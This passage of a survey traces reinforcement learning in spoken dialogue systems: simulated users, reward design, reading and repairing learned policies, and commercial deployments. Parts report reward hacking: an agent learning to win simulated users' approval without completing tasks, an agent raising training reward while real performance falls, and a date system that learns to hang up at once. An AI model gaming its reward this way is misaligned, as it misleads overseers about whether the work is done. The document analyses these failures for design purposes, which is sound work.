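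Eleven people then tried three policies, with 55 dialogues per policy. They thought they had completed 50 tasks with the policy that took the last turns into account, and 45 with each of the others, one learned from slot status alone and one hand-written. Frampton watched users grow frustrated when the system kept asking the same question. They spoke angrily or with exaggerated clarity, which made speech recognition worse. One user gave up after the hand-written policy asked "do you want something central?" four times.

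Here the fault lay in the state description. The two learned policies had the same reward and simulated users, and the one with more information in its state did better in simulation and with people. The evidence from people is modest, because the gain was only five tasks and the users' ratings didn't differ significantly. The hand-written policy also shows that designers can produce this fault without any learning.

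Some slots in the Communicator recordings seemed impossible to fill, perhaps because the recogniser couldn't cope with a caller's accent. The n-gram user simulators never reproduced this, because they only kept track of the last few turns. Frampton had planned to let the system learn when to give up on a slot and search without it, but dropped the idea because the situation never arose in simulation. Every learned policy filled and confirmed all its slots in every simulated test, while people thought that between 82% and 91% of their tasks were complete. Frampton had trained on one n-gram model and tested on the other, but this couldn't reveal the problem because both had the same short memory.

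A policy from other researchers, trained mostly to imitate the recorded systems, asked one user seven times what the hotel should be near. Frampton blames the training method, which had little data for a vast number of possible policies. That is plausible, but the state and the reward also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the training method was the cause.

### Language models as simulated users

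Developers of customer-service agents now often use a language model as the simulated user and describe the customer's goal in its instructions. The model's replies are far more fluent than those of an n-gram model, but they aren't necessarily closer to what people say.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with the people who played the customers in their τ-bench study. They combined measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. They gave all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would object. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above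 those with real people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

A simulator can match people on one measure and differ widely on another. As a simulated user, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Yet on tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with people, and groups of people differed by about 8 points. That simulator might be acceptable if the goal is only to estimate an agent's success rate, but training with it is riskier because the agent also adapts to the wording and patience of the replies.

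The gap also appears outside customer service. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a language model playing a person searching for information averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap across all kinds of behaviour combined. The simulators lacked some common human behaviour and produced some that had no human counterpart.

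A learning algorithm can exploit such differences. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an agent's errors, so an agent can learn to win their approval without completing the task. If the reward counted that approval as success, the reward would also be at fault.

In an experiment close to the one from 2005, *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a simulated user played by the same language model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much its replies vary. At the low temperature, the replies were more predictable, and the agent's training reward rose faster and higher. But its ability to complete tasks got worse because it had adapted to that simulator's habits. Choosing by training reward alone would have meant picking the wrong agent. Only the temperature differed, so this is fairly strong evidence that the simulator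 was responsible.

More realistic simulators may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a small model trained on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. This test used many more simulators than the three in Schatzmann and colleagues' study, and the result agrees with their finding that policies trained on better simulators transfer better. But the nine test users were also models, and if they are as patient as the language models Zhou and colleagues studied, an agent that asks too many questions could do well with all nine and still annoy real customers.

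## How did designers find unwanted policies, and what did they change?

When a telephone system does something that puzzles a customer, the developer has to fix that one action. In a hand-written system, this usually means editing a conditional statement. A learned policy has no such statement, and the value of each action depends on everything that can follow it. To change one action several turns into a call, the developer may therefore have to change the reward, the states, the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Tim Paek of Microsoft, in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), gave this as a reason companies would resist reinforcement learning.

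Suppose a customer complains that the system asks callers to confirm towns that already have a 90% probability of being correct. Under the usual reward and the assumptions of the earlier calculation, raising the turn penalty from 1 to 1.5 stops this, but it also makes the system abandon more callers. If the system needs eight more turns to finish, it will now give up when its chance of success is below 60%, rather than below 40%.

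Paek thought the reward was perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method. The system's behaviour is very sensitive to it, yet designers "almost always" set it by intuition. He expected developers to accept the default values and later wonder why the system behaved as it did, and thought they might be better off writing rules they understood. He also doubted that a fixed reward suits every caller, since someone comparing holiday prices may welcome a longer call than someone buying a ticket. Six years later, El Asri and colleagues still found no general framework for defining the reward.

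Paek also saw advantages in an explicit reward. Developers can see exactly what the system optimises, and they can use the reward as a measure in controlled experiments, such as testing the effect of adding a feature. Even a developer who rejects the learned policy can take ideas from it. Still, he thought the method was "probably not" ready for commercial use. Developers had long preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models because they could edit a grammar and predict the result, and he expected them to want at least as much control over the dialogue manager.

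### Reading the policy and its dialogues

NJFun's designers could read their entire policy. Singh and colleagues published it as a table of the 42 states in which the system had a choice, with the learned action in bold, so readers can look up where the system stops confirming a town. In several states neither action is in bold because their estimated values were identical, and the system still chose at random there. The table doesn't show how often each state occurs or how many calls support each choice, so an odd entry could be a serious fault or a guess about a situation that almost never arises.

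A POMDP has infinitely many possible belief states, so its policy doesn't fit in a table like this. Paek mentions an alternative, the finite-state controller, which resembles the flow charts that developers already use. Each box contains an action, and the recogniser's result determines which box comes next. The policy from the earlier save-or-delete example needs two boxes for questions, plus one each for saving and deleting:

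| Box | Action | If the system hears "save" | If it hears "delete" | If it hears a mumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ask | save | go to Doubt | stay in Start |
| Doubt | ask again | go to Start | delete | stay in Doubt |

A designer can see immediately that the system never deletes anything after a single answer. The last column also shows a possible fault, because a caller on a very bad line will hear the same question forever. Simulated dialogues would rarely show this. If each answer has a 20% chance of being a mumble, about one call in 3,000 starts with five mumbles in a row.

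With several slots and realistic recogniser output, a controller can have far too many boxes for a designer to read. *From research to industry* describes a more compact description tried by the French telephone company Orange. The system stored fewer than 20 typical states and compared each new situation with them, so a designer could get an overview of the policy by reading the action chosen for each typical state. The overview is least informative about calls that don't resemble any of these states.

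Designers can read sample dialogues without any special description of the policy, and doing so revealed the endless database searches in Cuayáhuitl's system. But a small sample can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one call in 200, someone who reads 50 transcripts has a 78% chance of missing it, even though a line that takes 10,000 calls a month will have about 50 bad calls. System logs can also make a bad call look good, because a mishearing that the caller didn't correct leaves no trace in them. The reader would have to listen to the recording to notice it.

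Researchers more often compared the learned policy's average reward with that of a hand-written one. Frampton and Lemon criticise the flight study of 2000 for reporting no average reward for its learned policy and comparing it with no other policy. Such a comparison can reveal poor learning, as it did for the A2C systems that scored worse than hanging up, but not an unintended policy, which by definition scores well. In the date example with the poor recogniser, hanging up would score higher than a hand-written policy that asks two narrow questions.

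Paek adds that these comparisons are usually unfair to the hand-written policy, because nobody has tuned it to the reward. Suppose its designer chose to confirm values below a belief of 0.7, when confirming those below 0.93 would earn more under the usual reward. If beliefs are spread evenly between the two thresholds, the hand-written policy loses an average of 1.75 points on values in that range by not confirming them. A learned policy could score higher for this reason alone, and the designer could remove the disadvantage by changing the threshold.

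### Testing a policy on calls that have already happened

NJFun's designers compared the learned policy with hand-written designs by averaging the rewards of the training calls whose random choices matched each design. This required no new callers, but few calls matched any given design. The winery call involved four random choices, so it had a 1 in 16 chance of matching a particular policy.

The designers also had a second estimate. From all 311 training calls, they had built an MDP that recorded how often each action led from one state to another, and they could calculate any policy's expected reward in this model. The model can combine the beginning of one call with the end of another if both pass through the same state, so it uses much more of the data. This works only if the state includes everything that affects the rest of the call. Expressed as completion rates, the two estimates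 were:

| Policy | Matching calls | Completed in matching calls | Completion predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 12 | 83% | 77% |
| Open questions, always confirm | 11 | 64% | 66% |
| Mixed initiative | 13 | 46% | 53% |
| Narrow questions, never confirm | 11 | 45% | 54% |
| Open questions, never confirm | 15 | 40% | 53% |
| Narrow questions, always confirm | 5 | 20% | 50% |

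The same two policies ranked highest under both estimates. To check the model more thoroughly, Singh and colleagues generated 1,000 random policies and compared the two estimates for each. With a perfect model, the points would fall on a line through zero with a slope of 1, apart from noise. The fitted line was close to this, and the correlation was clearly significant. This is good evidence that seven features were enough to describe the state of a call.

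The test on 1,000 random policies is weaker evidence of how the learned policy would perform with new callers, who completed 64% of their tasks instead of the predicted 77%. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest predicted value, which favours policies whose value the model overestimates. Random policies are as likely to be underestimated as overestimated, so a model can pass the test and still overestimate the policy that designers intend to use.

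The matching method's estimates are also biased, although Singh and colleagues call them unbiased. A call with five random choices has a 1 in 32 chance of matching, compared with 1 in 16 for a call with four, so a plain average gives too much weight to calls with few choices. NJFun often made an extra choice after a caller rejected a value, so the average tends to give too little weight to calls in which the system caught a mistake. Giving each five-choice call twice the weight of each four-choice call would correct this.

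### Three repairs for one fault

Once designers find an unwanted policy, they can remove an action, add a rule or change the reward. These repairs have different effects in the date system that hangs up at once. Its weights are 1 for each turn, 5 for each wrong value and 3 for each empty slot, and it misrecognizes 70% of values after the open question and 50% after a narrow one.

If the date system's designer bars closing in the opening state, as NJFun's designers did, but restricts nothing else, the best remaining policy is to ask for the day and then hang up. This costs 7.5, while asking for both values still costs 8, so the ban only delays the fault by one turn. NJFun avoided this because its designers had restricted the actions in every state. They also limited it to asking about each slot twice, after which it moved on and searched without that value, so callers it couldn't understand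 didn't get stuck.

A broader rule, that the system may not close until both slots are full, does produce the two narrow questions. The designer could also leave the actions alone and raise the weight on an empty slot from 3 to 4. Hanging up then costs 9, asking only for the day costs 8.5, and the two narrow questions still cost 8, so the system asks both. The rule and the new weight look equivalent until the telephone line gets worse:

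| Repair | Best policy with error rates of 0.7 and 0.5 | Best policy with error rates of 0.8 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| None | hang up at once | hang up at once |
| Bar closing in the opening state | ask for the day, then hang up | ask for the day, then hang up |
| Bar closing until both slots are full | two narrow questions | two narrow questions |
| Raise the weight on an empty slot to 4 | two narrow questions | hang up at once |

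The rule applies however poor the phone line is, but with the new weight the system may still do what the rule forbids if speech recognition is bad enough. Which is better depends on the service. If a clerk calls back everyone whose form is blank, leaving the form blank can be a sensible way to hand over the call, and the rule prevents it.

With the rule in place, the weights no longer explain why the system asks questions at all. It can't submit a form with an empty slot, so the designer could set the weight on empty slots to 0 or 100 without changing the system's behavior. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that the designer prefers a blank date to a wrong one, although the system never leaves a date blank. The reward still explains why the system asks two narrow questions instead of one open one, because the rule allows both.

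The rule also makes the score harder to use for comparing systems. Under the original weights, the average cost is 8 with the rule and 7 without it. A team that tracked only this number would think the rule had made the system worse and might remove it. They can still use the score to compare designs that all obey the rule.

### Rules around a learning system

Companies often need a guarantee that a penalty can't give, for example that a travel system will never print a ticket before asking for the departure city. Williams, in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (2008), objected to enforcing such requirements through the reward, because dialogue designers aren't used to working with penalties and because the state becomes more complicated when it has to record whatever the penalties depend on. The travel system's penalty for confirming a city the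 user hadn't mentioned had required such an addition to the state.

Williams instead had a hand-written program list the acceptable actions and the POMDP choose among them. Designers write the program's rules in ordinary code, much as they would for a conventional system.

Williams tested this on a telephone dialler that connects callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees. It could only ask for a name on the first turn. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and could transfer the call only after it had tried to confirm the employee. The reward was −1 per system action, plus 20 for a correct transfer and −20 for a wrong one. He compared this system with the existing hand-written dialler and with a POMDP that could take any action at any time. He trained on between 10 and 10,000 simulated dialogues and repeated each training run ten times.

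With enough training, both learned systems completed about the same share of calls and did better than the hand-written dialler. The system with rules needed far fewer dialogues to reach that level, and its results varied less between runs. All three took about four turns per call. Because Williams used the same simulator for training and testing, the results don't show how either learned system would handle real callers. He then installed one of the policies with rules on the laboratory's telephone system, with a web page that displayed the belief state and the chosen action during each call.

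The dialler's confirmation rule can require a confirmation that lowers the expected reward. Suppose again that a confirmation always exposes an error and that a repeated question then succeeds 80% of the time. With a gap of 40 points between a right and a wrong transfer, confirming is worthwhile below a belief of about 0.97. At 0.99, the rule still requires a confirmation, which loses about 0.7 points on average. Confirming at 0.99 would be worthwhile only if the gap were more than 126 points.

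This matters because both Paek and Williams proposed setting the reward by inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes a system or human operator that already behaves well and infers the reward that would make that behaviour optimal. If the algorithm observed the dialler but had no information about the rule, it would infer a reward that weights wrong transfers at least three times as heavily as Williams had specified. A system built elsewhere with that reward would confirm too much, even without the rule.

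### What companies put on the telephone

Paek and Roberto Pieraccini later assessed how useful such methods were to developers of commercial systems, in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008). Putois, Laroche and Bretier (2010), in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation*, cite them as finding that developers rejected fully automatic dialogue design as an uncontrollable black box. Putois and colleagues thought Williams's combination was a great step forward but still unsuitable for industry. Developers would need to know how to build and tune a POMDP, and although they controlled the list of actions, they would have no way to understand why the system chose one over another.

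Laroche, Putois and Bretier's system handled appointments for France Telecom's landline repair service, which received millions of calls a year. Developers drew an ordinary flow chart and inserted alternatives wherever they couldn't decide. The system could offer the caller an appointment time or ask the caller to suggest one. It could refer to itself as "I" or "we", or speak impersonally, and the developers also varied the wording and intonation of some sentences. *Optimising a Handcrafted Dialogue System Design* explains that the system learned to choose among designs, instead of choosing each dialogue move, partly to reduce the expertise required.

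The reward was 30 for an appointment, 10 for a transfer to a human operator and 0 if the caller hung up, with 1 point off each time the system failed to hear or understand. Callers had to accept an appointment explicitly, so the system could recognise success without a survey or an assigned task. The service went live with learning in October 2009, and Putois and colleagues describe it as the first commercial system of its kind. (They give its volume as about 8,000 appointments a week in one passage and about 8,000 calls a month in another, and don't explain the difference.)

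| | Random choices at the start | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment made | 51% | 70% |
| Transferred to an operator | 36% | 20% |
| Neither | 13% | 10% |
| Average reward before penalties | 18.9 | 23.0 |

The system learned to offer a time, because callers who had to suggest one hesitated or talked to someone else in the room, which made them harder to understand. It also learned to speak impersonally.

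These rewards could have produced a worse result. A transfer is worth a third of an appointment, so the system gets a higher total reward by not transferring callers if more than a third of them then make an appointment, even if the rest hang up. For example, turning 16 transfers into 6 appointments and 10 hang-ups would have raised the total by 20 points. But the share of calls that ended with neither an appointment nor a transfer fell slightly, so the system doesn't seem to have done this.

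The before-and-after comparison had no control group, but the addition of new servers accidentally provided something similar. The average score rose for 20 days, then dropped sharply after the company added the servers, each of which learned separately and began with random choices. The score then recovered, and by the second month the new servers had settled on the same policy as the old ones. A seasonal change in callers would not easily explain both the drop and the recovery. Callers who reached a new server also got poor service while it relearned what the old servers had already learned.

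The design tool displayed the results on the flow chart. A developer could select one wording of the appointment offer and see that 11.8% of callers gave no answer in time and that 80% of the recognised answers were acceptances. People still had to annotate the recordings to find out how often the recogniser had misrecognised an answer. Developers could remove an alternative that did badly, write a new one, or copy a successful one into another service. If a customer objected to the impersonal style, a developer could delete that branch without changing the reward.

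SpeechCycle, a New York company whose systems helped people with faulty cable television and internet connections, used a similar method on a much larger scale. Its developers added points called "Contenders" to the flow chart, where the system randomly sent each call to one of several hand-written alternatives. Software analysed the results and gradually sent more calls to the alternative that was most likely to be best, while still sending a few to the others in case conditions changed. In *Large-scale experiments on data-driven design of commercial spoken dialog systems* (2011), Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues reported on 26 Contenders and about 15 million calls. In *One Year of Contender* (2012), Suendermann and Pieraccini reported on 233 Contenders and 39 million calls.

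Their reward was

reward = trade-off factor × automation rate − average handling time

The automation rate is the share of calls that the system resolves without a human agent. The trade-off factor depends on agents' pay and on the costs of hosting and telephone lines, so the formula measures the company's savings. Suendermann and Pieraccini acknowledge that smooth and pleasant calls are important, but say that the businesses paying for such systems often insist on a measure tied directly to savings.

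If a call handled by an agent costs $5 and a minute of system time costs 10 cents (both invented prices), automating a call is worth 50 minutes of system time. Automating one more call in a hundred therefore justifies making every call up to half a minute longer. Under the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn, an extra percentage point of success justifies only a fifth of a turn more per call, or about two seconds if a turn takes ten. Callers' time affects SpeechCycle's reward only through what it costs the company, unless callers get impatient enough to hang up or ask for an agent.

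Suendermann and Pieraccini credit the ten most successful Contenders with about 100,000 additional automated calls a month. The most effective one, which tested ways of asking what was wrong with a caller's television, accounted for about 40,000. These figures are upper limits because they compare sending every call to the best alternative with sending every call to the worst. A designer choosing blindly between two versions would pick the better one half the time, so the expected gain from testing would be half as large. Gains from several Contenders in the same call can't be added together, because the best choice at one point can depend on what happened earlier in the call.

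In both companies' systems, developers had written every branch and were willing to let callers hear it. A bad reward could still make the system choose the wrong branch, but it couldn't add a new one. Even so, few companies followed them. In its later account, Orange describes commercial successes as very rare and says that developers put robust, readable and maintainable code ahead of performance. They kept choosing simpler systems over learning systems that had been shown to halve the number of failed dialogues.
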